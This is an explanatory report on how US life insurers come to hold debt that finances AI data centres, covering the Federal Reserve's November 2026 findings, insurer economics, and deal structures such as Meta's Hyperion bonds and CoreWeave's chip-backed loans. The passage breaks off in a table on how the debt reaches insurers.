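# AI data-centre debt in life insurers' portfolios

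## What was reported in November 2026, and how a life insurer invests

Artificial intelligence runs in data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips and the equipment that powers and cools them. The companies building them spend more than they want to pay out of earnings, so they borrow, partly from American life insurers. A life insurer sells life policies and annuities and invests the premiums until it has to pay. An annuity is a contract in which a saver hands over money and the insurer promises a set return or an income. Someone who bought an annuity for retirement may therefore depend, to a small degree, on a technology company continuing to pay rent for a data centre.

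During 2026, regulators, bank analysts and journalists began asking whether this puts policyholders at risk. A policyholder would lose money only if four things happened in turn. The insurer must hold enough of the debt to matter. Borrowers must then fail to pay on a larger scale than the debt's credit ratings suggested. The losses must use up the insurer's own capital. The guaranty association, a state body that pays the customers of a failed insurer up to a limit, must then leave part of the claim unpaid. The news of November 2026 is mostly about the first step, and it only partly establishes whether insurers hold that much of the debt.

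### The Federal Reserve's report

On 13 November the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, published its twice-yearly *Financial Stability Report*, a review of weak points in the financial system. It included a section called "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout". None of the five previous editions had such a section, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in the *Fortune* article *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*.

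Fed staff name life insurers among the holders of data-centre debt. A developer signs a lease with a large technology company and borrows the cost of construction against it. In Lichtenberg's account, the riskier slices of that borrowing sit with high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (investment funds that lend to smaller firms) and other private debt vehicles. The Fed has therefore said publicly that life insurers supply some of the money for data centres and hold some of the weaker debt as well as the safest, but it gave no dollar figure for their share and named no companies. It did put the exposure of the biggest US banking groups at nearly $1 trillion, but that broad figure covers major technology companies, data-centre developers, special-purpose vehicles for AI (companies that each own one project and borrow against it), private credit vehicles and utilities.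 For insurers, the commonly cited count comes from Barclays analysts, who went through the industry's holdings that autumn.

The Fed's totals for the debt as a whole are firmer. Between January and October 2026 companies issued more than $680 billion of debt to pay for advanced computing, about five times the $130 billion they issued in all of 2023. The amount of such debt outstanding in public markets passed $1.1 trillion. Adding the two figures would count some debt twice, because some of the debt issued in 2026 is also in the outstanding total. Neither figure includes all private credit, which is loans and bonds that borrowers arrange directly with investors and that do not trade on public markets. The Fed acknowledged that these deals make the full total harder to measure. This matters more for insurers than for most investors, because private credit has been one of their main purchases.

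According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a chapter-by-chapter summary for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, technology companies with investment-grade ratings issued most of this debt. Rating agencies give these ratings to borrowers they consider unlikely to default. Until this year at least, the largest cloud-computing companies, known as hyperscalers, could cover much of their building from cash flow, but they now borrow heavily. Advanced computing made up less than 6% of investment-grade bonds issued by non-financial companies in 2023 and about 31% in 2026.

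Life insurers are among the biggest buyers of American corporate bonds. An insurer that bought new non-financial investment-grade bonds in proportion to what companies were selling this year would have put about 31 cents of every dollar into AI infrastructure, without taking any view on AI. Some of the data-centre debt in insurers' portfolios must therefore be ordinary bonds of very rich companies. These are a different sort of exposure from a risky slice of a developer's construction debt, but a headline figure for "AI debt at insurers" can easily mix the two.

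The Fed also counted promises that do not appear as debt. Seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) have signed more than $1 trillion of leases that have not yet started. They have committed a further $2 trillion or more through take-or-pay contracts, which require a customer to pay whether or not it uses the service, and residual value guarantees, which require the guarantor to make up the difference if an asset is worth less than an agreed sum when a lease ends. Such promises let a strong company support a weaker borrower's project without any immediate effect on its own balance sheet, and they are often the reason a lender agrees to lend.

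Three days after the report came out, Michael Barr, a Fed governor, discussed these figures in Milan. In *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026), he put the "potential maximum nominal value" of the seven companies' off-balance-sheet obligations above $3 trillion, and expected the debt on their balance sheets to exceed $800 billion by the end of the year. Financing was only one subject of the speech, and Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns of AI risks to financial system* (2026) opens with the dangers to trading and cybersecurity.

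The $3 trillion figure is a maximum nominal value, so it counts each guarantee in full, although a guarantor pays only when the asset falls short, and it counts rent due in fifteen years as if it were due today. The Fed itself cautioned that the sum is not directly comparable with debt, so it would be wrong to read it as a hidden debt nearly four times the visible one. Barr's argument about opacity is more useful here. He said that complex arrangements make it harder for investors to work out who bears the losses, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026), and that selling can get worse in a downturn because "it is hard to know where risk resides". An annuity holder has little chance of locating that risk from an insurer's annual statement.

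### What the 87% figure counts

The Hong Kong newspaper 信報 put 87% in the headline of *聯儲局調查*, its report on the same document. That is the share of the Fed's survey contacts who mentioned AI when Fed staff asked them about dangers to financial stability, up from 50% in the survey published in May. No other risk was mentioned nearly as often in the autumn.

It is easy to read too much into the 87% figure because the survey was small. In September and October, Fed staff asked 23 people at broker-dealers, banks, investment funds and advisory firms, so 87% is 20 people. For the May edition they asked 20 people, according to the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, so 50% was ten. The increase is large and probably reflects a real change of mood, but three people answering differently would have shifted the autumn result by 13 percentage points. Neither description of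 the sample mentions anyone who works at an insurer.

Contacts could name as many risks as they liked, so the shares add up to far more than 100%. A broad fall in risky assets was mentioned by 52%, higher long-term interest rates by 48%, cyberattacks by 43%, and the sustainability of government debt also by 43%. The shares show how many contacts mentioned each risk, not how likely they think a crisis is. The Federal Reserve printed a notice with the spring results that the answers should not be taken as the views of its Board or of the New York Fed, whose staff ask the questions.

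According to 樊's summary, contacts thought cyberattacks and government debt would do the most harm, though they mentioned AI most often. The "AI" category covered high share prices, AI-driven cyberattacks and the complicated financing of data centres. Only the last is directly about the debt in insurers' portfolios, and the 87% figure combines it with the others. The survey is decent evidence that financial professionals have become nervous about AI, but it is close to worthless as evidence about life insurance.

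### What lenders and borrowers were saying

People in the industry said more about insurers than the Fed did. On 18 November Marc Rowan, chief executive of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, forecast that AI infrastructure might need as much as $8 trillion of financing, with insurance and retirement savings as an important source. He expected insurers to play a larger part than banks. 凤凰网's *AI烧钱谁来买单？* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg story, adds that Apollo and its life insurer, Athene, had just made a record amount of new loans in a quarter. Big banks now dominate the ten largest bond issuers, but Rowan also predicted that six of the ten might be technology companies within three or four years.

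Rowan is not a neutral forecaster. Apollo manages more than $1 trillion and makes money partly by arranging loans of this kind, so his prediction of $8 trillion in demand also promotes its business. That figure is about seven times the public debt that the Fed found outstanding, and most of it has not yet been lent. But Rowan has a close view of where the money comes from, and his interests give him no obvious reason to mislead people about that.

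Rowan also noted that most of the spending so far comes from a few large companies that make money in other businesses. He contrasted them with the "neoclouds", which buy AI chips in bulk and rent out the computing power. Some neoclouds have a market value of $50 billion to $60 billion and yet pay 15% on their bonds. In his view, a company of that size may offer investors a return, but its size does not guarantee safety.

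CoreWeave, one of the best-known neoclouds, had said a month earlier that it wanted insurers' money. Its co-founder Brannin McBee described the funds available from insurers as unlimited, according to 金融界's *险资成 AI 算力新金主* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site. CoreWeave had already raised more than $35 billion that year through loans against its chips, high-yield bonds, convertible bonds and new shares. At the end of June it had about $52 billion of debt and lease obligations. McBee planned to win investment-grade ratings for more of the chip-backed debt, and eventually for the company. CoreWeave had previously obtained such a rating for an $8.5 billion loan secured by computing equipment and a contract with Meta. It hoped to repeat this with contracts from AI laboratories whose credit is weaker than Meta's.

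This statement shows a borrower shaping its debt to suit insurers, which is a stronger sign of where the market is heading than a general forecast. It is still only a statement of intent and doesn't measure what insurers have bought.

The argument predates the November reports. In June, Lucas (2026) wrote in *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators set common standards, was looking into the credit risk of data-centre investments and whether their ratings would hold up. The most hostile version of the case came in August, in Dayen's (2026) *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, published in the left-leaning magazine *The American Prospect*. Dayen argued that private credit firms own much of the AI-related debt, that their parent companies often own life insurers, and that those insurers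 serve as "dumping grounds for bad loans" with state guaranty funds behind them. This charge concerns motive as well as risk, and it needs evidence that the loans are bad, which neither the Fed's totals nor Rowan's forecast provides.

### How a life insurer earns its living

McBee's "unlimited" is wrong, and the reason lies in how a life insurer makes money.

Suppose a saver pays $100,000 for a five-year annuity at a guaranteed 4% a year. At the end of the term the insurer owes her about $121,700. It invests her money in bonds and loans that yield 5.5%. If every borrower pays, and the insurer can reinvest the interest at the same rate, it ends up with about $130,700. The difference of about $9,000 has to cover the agent's commission, staff, tax and any loans that go bad, and the rest is profit. Insurers call the gap between the two rates, here 1.5 percentage points a year, the investment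 spread.

Other products pay out on different schedules. With a life policy, the customer may pay premiums for decades before the insurer pays a lump sum at death. With a lifetime income annuity, the insurer pays every month until the customer dies, and loses money on customers who live unusually long. In each case the insurer collects money before it pays out, often long before, and what it earns by investing that money in the meantime determines much of its profit.

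The insurer puts the saver's $100,000 into its general account, the pool of investments that backs all its guaranteed promises. If those investments do badly, the insurer takes the loss first and still owes her $121,700. With a variable annuity, the customer's money goes into a separate account instead, and the customer bears the gains and losses directly. The dispute over AI debt is about the general account, where the customer has a guarantee but usually doesn't know which investments back it.

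An insurer's statutory surplus is its assets minus its liabilities under the regulators' accounting rules. It absorbs investment losses before they reach customers. The example below is a small insurer with invented but fairly ordinary proportions.

| Assets in the general account | $ million | Liabilities and surplus | $ million |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Publicly traded bonds | 600 | Promises to policyholders | 930 |
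| Private loans and bonds | 250 | Statutory surplus | 70 |
| Mortgages | 100 | | |
| Cash | 50 | | |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **Total** | **1,000** |

If the assets yield 5.5% on average, they bring in $55 million a year. Crediting 4% on $930 million of promises costs $37.2 million. If running the company costs another $8 million, the insurer makes $9.8 million before tax, a 14% return on its $70 million of surplus.

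Small changes in yield have a large effect on that profit. If the insurer sells $200 million of its public bonds and buys private loans that pay one percentage point more, its income rises by $2 million and its profit by a fifth. If it instead put the $200 million into bonds paying 15%, the yield Rowan quoted for some neocloud bonds, its profit would nearly triple, but investors demand 15% only when they doubt that the borrower will pay in full. Competition also pushes insurers toward higher yields, because savers and their advisers compare the rates on offer. If this insurer has to credit 4.5% across its book instead of 4% to match a rival's annuities, its profit falls from $9.8 million to about $5.2 million, and the obvious way to recover the difference is to buy assets that yield more.

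Losses also come out of this small surplus. A 10% loss on the $200 million the insurer moved would be $20 million, equal to ten years of the extra yield, and would cut surplus from $70 million to $50 million unless the year's earnings offset part of it. A 35% loss would wipe out the surplus, and the insurer would still owe policyholders $930 million. State regulators would intervene well before that point, but the example shows why the size of a holding should be compared with surplus. Here the $200 million is a fifth of the assets but nearly three times the surplus, so comparing it only with assets understates the risk.

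Surplus also limits how much money the insurer can take in and invest. To take on another $1 billion of promises at the same ratio, it would need about $75 million more surplus, which has to come from retained profits or outside investors. Regulators also set a minimum, called risk-based capital, which rises with the riskiness of the assets. Weakly rated bonds require more capital than strongly rated ones, which is presumably why CoreWeave wants investment-grade ratings before it goes to insurers.

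### Why hard-to-sell debt suits them

How a life insurer invests depends heavily on how long its promises last. Suppose the insurer in the table has guaranteed 4% for ten years but has bought two-year bonds. If yields have fallen to 3% when the bonds mature, and it reinvests everything at that rate, its general account earns $30 million a year, while it must credit $37.2 million in interest, before operating costs. Ten-year bonds at 5.5% would have avoided this shortfall. An insurer with long-term promises therefore looks for long-term assets, and a data-centre developer that wants to fix its borrowing cost for many years can supply them.

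The insurer can also hold debt that is hard to sell. Bank depositors can withdraw their money within hours, but annuity holders who leave early usually pay a surrender charge, a fee that shrinks over several years, and most people drawing a lifetime income cannot withdraw the capital. The insurer can therefore forecast fairly well when it will need cash, and can hold a loan until the borrower repays it. Many other investors want to be able to sell, so they ask for extra yield on a loan with no ready market. The insurer earns that extra yield even though it does not expect to need to sell.

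Accounting rules also help. A US life insurer generally carries a performing bond at its purchase cost, adjusted gradually towards the sum due at maturity, rather than at its market price. If nervous investors push down the price of data-centre bonds, an insurer that is still collecting its interest may report no loss in its surplus. There is a fair argument for this, since a temporary fall in price should matter little to a lender who never has to sell. But it also means that problems with the bonds can take a while to appear in the accounts.

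凤凰网 reports Rowan as saying that companies come to the private markets when they want to move assets off their balance sheets through complex project financing, which creates long-term investments for others. A technology company gets its data centre without reporting the whole cost as debt, and an insurer gets a long stream of payments at a higher yield than the company's ordinary bonds offer.

A five-year annuity is a good way to fund a five-year loan but a much poorer way to fund a twenty-year one. Once surrender charges expire, a jump in interest rates or alarming news can lead customers to withdraw their money at the same time, and the insurer then has to raise cash by selling whatever it can. It would sell its public bonds first, leaving private loans as a larger share of a smaller general account.

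## The kinds of AI data-centre debt, and what repays each

AI infrastructure debt is money that companies borrow to pay for data centres, the power and cooling equipment in them, or the chips that do the computing. It includes public bonds and private loans, with credit quality ranging from excellent to poor. This definition excludes leases that have not started and guarantees that nobody has had to honour, because no lender has yet handed over money for them. It also excludes the bonds of electric utilities, though that is more debatable. Entergy Louisiana planned three gas-fired power plants, initially estimated to cost $3.2 billion, for a single Meta campus, according to *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* (Miller, 2026), a legal filing for two non-profit groups that want the state regulator to re-examine the project. But Entergy collects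 from all its customers, so its bondholders depend only partly on Meta.

This definition is based on what the money buys, which is not a good guide to who will repay it. Two bonds can finance identical buildings, while repayment depends on Meta's advertising income for one and on a start-up renewing a contract for the other. Insurers care mostly about repayment, so the table groups the debt by what repays it.

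| Kind of debt | Borrower | What repays it | Collateral | What lenders can claim on default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bond | A hyperscaler | The whole company's earnings | None | A share of the company's value, alongside its other unsecured creditors |
| Lease-backed bond or loan | A special-purpose vehicle that owns a campus | A hyperscaler's rent, plus any guarantee | The campus, the lease and the guarantee | The vehicle's property and its contractual rights against the tenant |
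| Construction loan | A developer's project company | Mostly a new, longer loan once the building is finished | The site, the unfinished building and the signed lease | The site, and the chance to finish the building and collect the rent |
| Data-centre securitisation | A vehicle that owns finished data centres | Tenants' rents, and often refinancing | The buildings and their leases | The rents, then the proceeds of selling the buildings |
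| Chip-backed loan | A cloud company's subsidiary | Customers' payments for computing | The chips and the customer contracts | The subsidiary's chips, contracts and cash |

### What the lenders rely on

A hyperscaler's ordinary bond is the simplest of these. In its quarterly report to March 2026, Meta listed $58.75 billion of senior unsecured notes, which are bonds not backed by any particular asset. Hyperscalers' bonds mature in anywhere from a few years to several decades. Meta's long-dated ones yielded about 5.5% in November 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* comparison of AI deals that Miller attached to the filing. Meta owes its bondholders the same amount even if one of its data centres stands empty. It made a net profit of $26.8 billion in the first three months of 2026.

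At the end of March Meta had also signed $182.9 billion of leases that had not yet begun and $237.7 billion of other contracts that it could not cancel, many of them for cloud capacity, servers and data centres. If Meta failed, those landlords and suppliers would generally rank alongside its bondholders. An ordinary Meta bond is therefore exposed to AI, but only through the finances of the whole company.

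With a lease-backed bond, the special-purpose vehicle that borrows has no income except rent, so lenders study the lease. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a guide by a law firm that advised on two of the largest deals, lists the provisions they look for. The initial lease period should be long enough for the rent to repay most or all of the debt. Fifteen years is common, and rating agencies give little or no credit for a renewal that the tenant can refuse. The tenant should have no right to end the lease simply because it wants to. It should also pay for taxes, insurance and maintenance (a triple-net lease), so that these costs don't come out of the rent. If the tenant is a subsidiary, its parent should guarantee the rent from the day the subsidiary signs the lease.

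If the landlord defaults, lenders who seize the campus want the tenant to stay, because an AI data centre with a paying tenant is worth far more than an empty one. The tenant therefore agrees in advance to keep paying rent to whoever replaces the landlord. In return, the new landlord promises not to evict the tenant as long as it pays.

A $14 billion bond for an Oracle campus in Michigan follows this pattern closely. The rating agency KBRA rated the notes BBB, one step above the lowest investment grade, and found that rent from four triple-net leases could repay them without any renewal. In KBRA's main forecast, the project's income averages 1.14 times its annual debt payments. That margin would be too thin for a business with uncertain sales, but it is reasonable for a landlord whose tenant owes a fixed rent.

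Construction loans come earlier in a project's life. Banks or private credit funds pay for the building work, and a longer-term bond repays them once the campus is finished and earning rent. The largest example in the *Journal*'s comparison is a $38 billion loan for two campuses, in Texas and Wisconsin, that the developer Vantage Data Centers is building for Oracle. The loan lasts five years and cost about 6.4% when the *Journal* reported it, nearly two percentage points more than Oracle's comparable bond. According to *Study*, findvalue23's investment-blog account of several AI deals, the borrower pays only interest during construction and starts to repay principal when the campuses open. Oracle has signed a 15-year lease, but the loan comes due after only a few years of rent. Most of the $38 billion will therefore have to come from new lenders, and the original lenders bear the risk that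 nobody will want to refinance the loan on acceptable terms.

OpenAI is the eventual user of those two campuses and has agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle. Oracle has promised to pay rent, so the lenders don't need to lend to OpenAI directly. But Oracle may well need OpenAI's money to pay that rent comfortably, which leaves the lenders indirectly exposed to OpenAI.

In a data-centre securitisation, the owner transfers buildings that are already operating to a vehicle, which sells notes and pays investors from the rents. The notes usually come in several classes, and the most senior is paid first. The owner typically plans to refinance after five to seven years, although the legal deadline for repayment may be decades away. Yields depend on the class, and senior notes usually yield somewhat more than corporate bonds with the same rating.

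The number of buildings behind these notes varies widely. KBRA's *QTS Thunder Managing Issuer, LLC Up to $3.6 Billion of Senior Secured* covers 12 finished data centres in five American cities, all let to hyperscale tenants with investment-grade ratings. Another deal that KBRA rated, for the operator Flexential, is backed by 28 data centres, and a third, which KBRA (2026) rated in July, by one building in Virginia. All three avoid the risk that construction will run late, but repayment still depends on finding another tenant when a lease ends. They remain exposed to the problem described in GlobalCapital's opinion piece *S&P is right to keep triple-A away from data center ABS*, which argues that these are specialised buildings, often with very few tenants, and that no recession has yet tested the newer ones.

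Chip-backed loans are usually the shortest, because chips lose value much faster than buildings. They can also be expensive. In late 2025 Apollo was offering investors a share in a loan of up to $12.5 billion to a vehicle that would buy chips and rent them to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The *Journal* reported an interest rate of 10.5% and a five-year term, with the average dollar repaid in two and a half years. Investors might also receive a bonus if the chips held their value, which is unusual for a loan and makes it partly resemble an investment in used computer equipment.

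### How Meta financed Hyperion

In October 2025 Meta announced a joint venture to build and own Hyperion, a campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, with a planned capacity of about two gigawatts (Meta, 2025). Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private-credit firm, hold 80% of the venture and Meta holds 20%. The partners estimate that the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment will cost about $27 billion. Their description of the project doesn't include servers, so Hyperion's lenders have probably not financed the chips.

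The special-purpose vehicle, Beignet Investor LLC, sold $27.3 billion of bonds in October 2025 at an interest rate of 6.58%, to be repaid gradually by 2049. S&P Global Ratings rated the bonds A+ (*Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*), one step below its AA- rating for Meta itself. An insurer that bought $100 million of these bonds instead of Meta's own would earn roughly $1.1 million more each year, which is close to the extra percentage point that greatly increased the invented insurer's profit earlier.

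The owners' own money gives bondholders little protection against losses. Meta said that Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash and that Meta took about $3 billion out. The *Journal* put Blue Owl's investment at about $3 billion. The two accounts are probably compatible, because Meta also said that Blue Owl would borrow part of its contribution from bond investors. If the *Journal*'s figure is right, and Meta's 20% stake represents the $1.3 billion it had already spent, the owners have supplied about 14% of the total and bondholders the rest.

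Accounts also differ on whether Beignet is the joint venture itself or the company through which Blue Owl holds its 80% stake in the venture. This could affect what bondholders would seize after a default, and a campus is better collateral than shares in the company that owns it. Either way, the money to repay bondholders comes from Meta.

Meta's leases begin in 2029. The lease on each building runs for four years at first, and Meta can extend it to 20 years in total. Meta estimates the rent for the first terms at about $12.31 billion, less than half of what Beignet borrowed. If Meta stays for the full 20 years, its rent pays the interest and gradually repays the principal. But it can decline to renew when each four-year term ends, in 2033, 2037, 2041 and 2045.

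Four years is very short for this kind of lease. Hyperscalers used to sign for 10 to 15 years, according to *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026), an article in the bond-market trade magazine IFR. They now want shorter terms because their chips may become obsolete and they don't know how profitable AI will be. Shorter terms can also reduce the lease liabilities they report. Under US rules, a company counts a possible renewal as a liability only when it is "reasonably certain" to renew, so Meta can plan to use Hyperion for 20 years without reporting 20 years of rent.

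This flexibility would normally worry lenders, so Meta took on other obligations to reassure them. According to findvalue23, it must pay full rent from the agreed start date even if construction is late, although it gets credits back over time, and it must pay any construction costs above 105% of the budget. Most importantly, it gave the venture a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. The guaranteed value, or threshold, starts at about $28 billion across the campus and declines over time. Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) credits the guarantee with setting off a bidding war among lenders before the deal closed.

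Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it considers a payment unlikely. It discloses a maximum possible loss on the venture of $45.99 billion, made up of its stake, the first four years of rent, its remaining funding commitments and the most it could owe under the guarantee. That is about $19 billion more than the campus is expected to cost.

### Where the money goes if Meta leaves

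Suppose that Meta gives up all the buildings in 2033, after one term, and, for simplicity, that Beignet repays its bonds in 20 equal annual payments of about $2.5 billion. Most of each early payment would go on interest, so after four payments Beignet would have repaid only $3.1 billion of principal and would still owe about $24.2 billion.

Blue Owl must then try to sell the campus. The proceeds go first to the bondholders and then to Blue Owl, and Meta pays whatever it owes under the guarantee. The table assumes that the threshold has fallen to $26 billion by 2033, an invented figure because Meta's report gives no year-by-year schedule. The table also ignores selling costs and any interest due during the sale.

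| $ billion, in 2033 | The campus keeps its value | It loses half its value | The appraisal is too high |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Appraised value | 28.0 | 14.0 | 20.0 |
| Price at sale | 28.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| Meta's guarantee payment | 0.0 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| Total available | 28.0 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| Bonds outstanding | 24.2 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| **Left for the owners, or bondholders' loss** | **3.8** | **1.8** | **−3.2** |

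The middle column shows why lenders liked the guarantee. The campus has lost half its value, but the bondholders lose nothing because Meta covers the fall. Even if the campus were worthless, Meta would owe $26 billion, slightly less than its net profit for the first quarter of 2026, and the bonds would be safe as long as Meta could pay.

The last column depends on how the guarantee works, which Meta and the *Journal* describe differently. In its quarterly report, Meta says it would pay the gap between the threshold and the property's "fair value at that time". The *Journal* says Meta would make up the difference if the sale brought in less than investors were owed, which would rule out the loss in the last column. If the guarantee works strictly as Meta describes it, bondholders could lose money whenever the property sells for less than its appraised value. This seems a real possibility,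 because only a handful of companies could use a campus of this size in rural Louisiana.

In a passage that Miller's expert witness quotes, S&P judged that the guarantee would repay the remaining debt "in most plausible cases" if Meta chose not to renew. The outcome depends largely on whether the threshold stays above the debt as both decline. On the same assumption of equal payments, Beignet would owe about $20.3 billion at the 2037 exit, $15.1 billion in 2041 and $8.5 billion in 2045. MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), an unsigned digest of reporting on the deal, cites a JPMorgan strategist as saying that the guarantee exceeds the debt at every date. This fits S&P's judgement but is second-hand, and the threshold schedule would be better evidence than either.

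The 16-year limit probably doesn't leave much of a gap, even though the bond lasts until 2049. Meta's last chance to leave comes at the end of the sixteenth year. If it renews then, it owes rent for four more years, and the bonds should be fully repaid by the end of that period.

Meta is most likely to leave if it needs much less computing than it expected. Other companies would probably need less too, so the campus would be hard to sell just when Beignet had to sell it. The bondholders would then rely almost entirely on Meta's guarantee. Meta seems happy with the arrangement. In July 2026 it used the same structure for another campus, with an outside partner owning 80%, four-year leases and a declining guarantee, according to a commentary in TheStreet Pro's *More Tales From Nvidia* (2026).

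### What CoreWeave borrows against

CoreWeave's $8.5 billion investment-grade loan also depends on Meta, but on a different kind of promise. CoreWeave calls the loan DDTL 4.0, short for "delayed draw term loan". The lenders, who include insurers, commit the money at the start, and CoreWeave draws it in stages as it buys and installs chips. When the loan closed in March 2026, CoreWeave could draw about $7.5 billion, and the rest would become available once the equipment was running steadily. Interest is either about 5.9% fixed or 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight loans in dollars. The debt matures in March 2032. Moody's rated it A3 and DBRS rated it A (low), both in the lower part of the A range.

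The borrower is a subsidiary, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII. Its lenders have a claim on substantially everything it owns, including the chips and the Meta contracts, which Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) values at $19 billion or more. The loan is non-recourse, so if the subsidiary can't pay, the lenders can't pursue CoreWeave for the rest. In exchange, they are paid first from the money these contracts bring in. Cape Fear Advisors analysed seven of CoreWeave's loan agreements in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (2026) and found that each deal's cash goes into its own account and pays its own loan first.

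The subsidiary rents the space that houses the chips. It took over leases on two data halls in North Dakota from its parent when the loan closed, according to The Energy Mag's *Applied Digital Modifies Ellendale Data Center Leases Following CoreWeave Credit Upgrade* (2026). The parent's lease resumes when the subsidiary's ends. A lender that seized the chips would therefore own equipment in a rented hall. To earn anything from the equipment, the lender would have to keep paying the landlord and the power company, and find someone to run it.

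CoreWeave has announced the loan's final date but not its instalments. As a rough guide, if the subsidiary has drawn the full $8.5 billion and repays it in five equal annual payments at 5.9%, it would pay about $2 billion a year and $10 billion in all. That is a little over half the reported minimum value of the Meta contracts. The rest has to cover power, rent and staff before CoreWeave makes a profit. The contract also lasts at least as long as the loan. CoreWeave has said that, until the summer of 2026, this was true of all its delayed draw loans backed by customer contracts. If everything goes to plan, Meta's payments should repay the lenders without their having to rely on the resale value of six-year-old chips.

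But in the contract behind DDTL 4.0, Meta is buying a service from CoreWeave, whereas at Hyperion it has to start paying rent on a fixed date even if the builders are late. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave* (2026), the customer's duty to pay under CoreWeave's filed contracts depends on CoreWeave delivering the computing. If CoreWeave installs the chips late or runs them badly, Meta may owe less, or nothing, however healthy its finances are. Repayment of DDTL 4.0 therefore depends on CoreWeave's performance as well as Meta's credit.

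The advance rates in CoreWeave's other loans, meaning the share of the cost that lenders will finance, show how lenders rank its customers. According to the same analysis, lenders in one facility finance 90% against contracts that press reports link to Microsoft, but only 75% against contracts linked to OpenAI. In November CoreWeave said that its deal loans could cover 70% to 100% of the equipment cost. At 100%, the company has put in none of its own money to absorb the first losses on the chips.

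CoreWeave closed DDTL 5.0, a $3.1 billion facility, in May. Friedman's *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt* points out that it has the same lead banks and the same type of subsidiary as DDTL 4.0. However, the two customers behind it have credit below investment grade. Moody's rated the loan Ba2, five steps below DDTL 4.0, and CoreWeave pays 4.5 percentage points above SOFR instead of 2.25. That difference comes to $2.25 million a year on every $100 million borrowed. The two loans also have similar maturities, so the weaker customers probably account for most of it.

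In August CoreWeave went further with DDTL 5.5, a $2.6 billion facility that lasts about five years, although the contracts behind it last three years on average. CoreWeave (2026) presented this as a sign of "lender confidence in long-term GPU demand" (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing). If the loan is repaid evenly, about $1 billion will still be owed when the average contract ends. The lenders will recover that only if customers who haven't signed yet rent the chips, which will by then be three years old.

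Investors have become much more nervous about CoreWeave itself. Its own bonds, which are not secured by particular chips or contracts, recently yielded 16%, according to the German market report *CoreWeave nimmt günstigen 4 Milliarden-Kredit auf* (2026). In early December the company set terms on another loan for equipment to serve Meta, for $4.3 billion over six years. Lenders had placed more than $8 billion of orders, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026). *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (Ehsan, 2026) puts the rate at about 7%, less than half the yield on CoreWeave's own bonds but over a percentage point more than the fixed rate on DDTL 4.0 in March. Higher interest rates generally may explain some of the rise, but lenders may also have considered that Meta pays only if CoreWeave delivers.

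### Which of these are loans to a hyperscaler

One way to sort these deals is by who would still have to pay if demand for AI computing collapsed, leaving the buildings half empty and the chips nearly worthless.

The holder of an ordinary Meta bond could still rely on the whole of Meta for repayment. Hyperion's bondholders would be in nearly the same position, apart from a possible gap between the campus's appraised value and its sale price. The rating agencies disagree on how to count Meta's guarantee. IFR reports that S&P adds nothing to Meta's debt for it, because an independent appraisal puts the campus well above the threshold. Moody's has said it may adjust companies' debt for such promises, and one of its analysts told IFR that the accounting does not match the "expected economics" of the deal. For lenders, Moody's has the better argument, because they are paying for protection in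 case the appraisal is wrong, and Meta would then owe the money.

The Michigan bond is a loan to Oracle in the same sense, though the lease is firmer and Oracle is a weaker company. Its rating was only two steps above junk in February. Vantage's $38 billion construction loan also depends on Oracle, and its lenders remain exposed to that risk until the campuses are built and then refinanced.

In a securitisation, a hyperscaler owes rent until its lease ends. After that, the investors have a claim on a specialised building. An insurer whose notes fall due well before the lease ends therefore takes much the same risk as a lender to the tenant. If the notes fall due after the lease ends, repayment also depends on the building's value.

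A hyperscaler can be named in a deal's announcement without fully backing the debt. Clifford Chance describes deals in which the hyperscaler's support starts only when the rent does, is capped, or is absent. In those deals, investors bear the risk that the campus is late or ends up worth little, and the bonds have junk ratings. Once the hyperscaler has a binding obligation, the form of that obligation seems to matter less. Clifford Chance compares two similar bonds from the same developer, one with a hyperscaler as tenant and the other with a hyperscaler guaranteeing an unrated tenant. Investors asked for only about 0.2 percentage points more on the second, and other differences between the deals could explain some of that.

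Repayment of DDTL 4.0 depends on Meta's credit if CoreWeave performs, and on the value of used chips if it doesn't. The customers behind DDTL 5.0 have weak credit. DDTL 5.5 also depends on a future market for old chips, and the xAI loan depended on rent from a young company. CoreWeave's 16% bonds rely on the credit of CoreWeave as a whole, but its most dependable income goes first to the lenders on each deal.

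An insurer's list of investments may not make clear whose money repays each debt, because it normally names the borrower. An insurer could hold a Meta bond, a Beignet bond and a piece of DDTL 4.0, listed under three seemingly unrelated companies, and depend on Meta's payments for all three.

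## How the debt gets from a data centre to an insurer

An insurer can buy a Meta bond from a bank's trading desk in a few minutes. Data-centre debt can also reach the insurer through a loan arranged by its parent company, a note repaid from a fund's investments, or a reinsurer in Bermuda. More companies collect fees along these longer routes, and the insurer's annual statement usually gives less information about the data centre.

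| Route | Who arranges the debt | Who earns a fee | What the insurer's US filing lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bond | Investment banks | The banks | The hyperscaler's bond |
| Private placement | Banks, or an asset manager | The arranger, and any manager the insurer hires | A bond or loan of the special-purpose vehicle |
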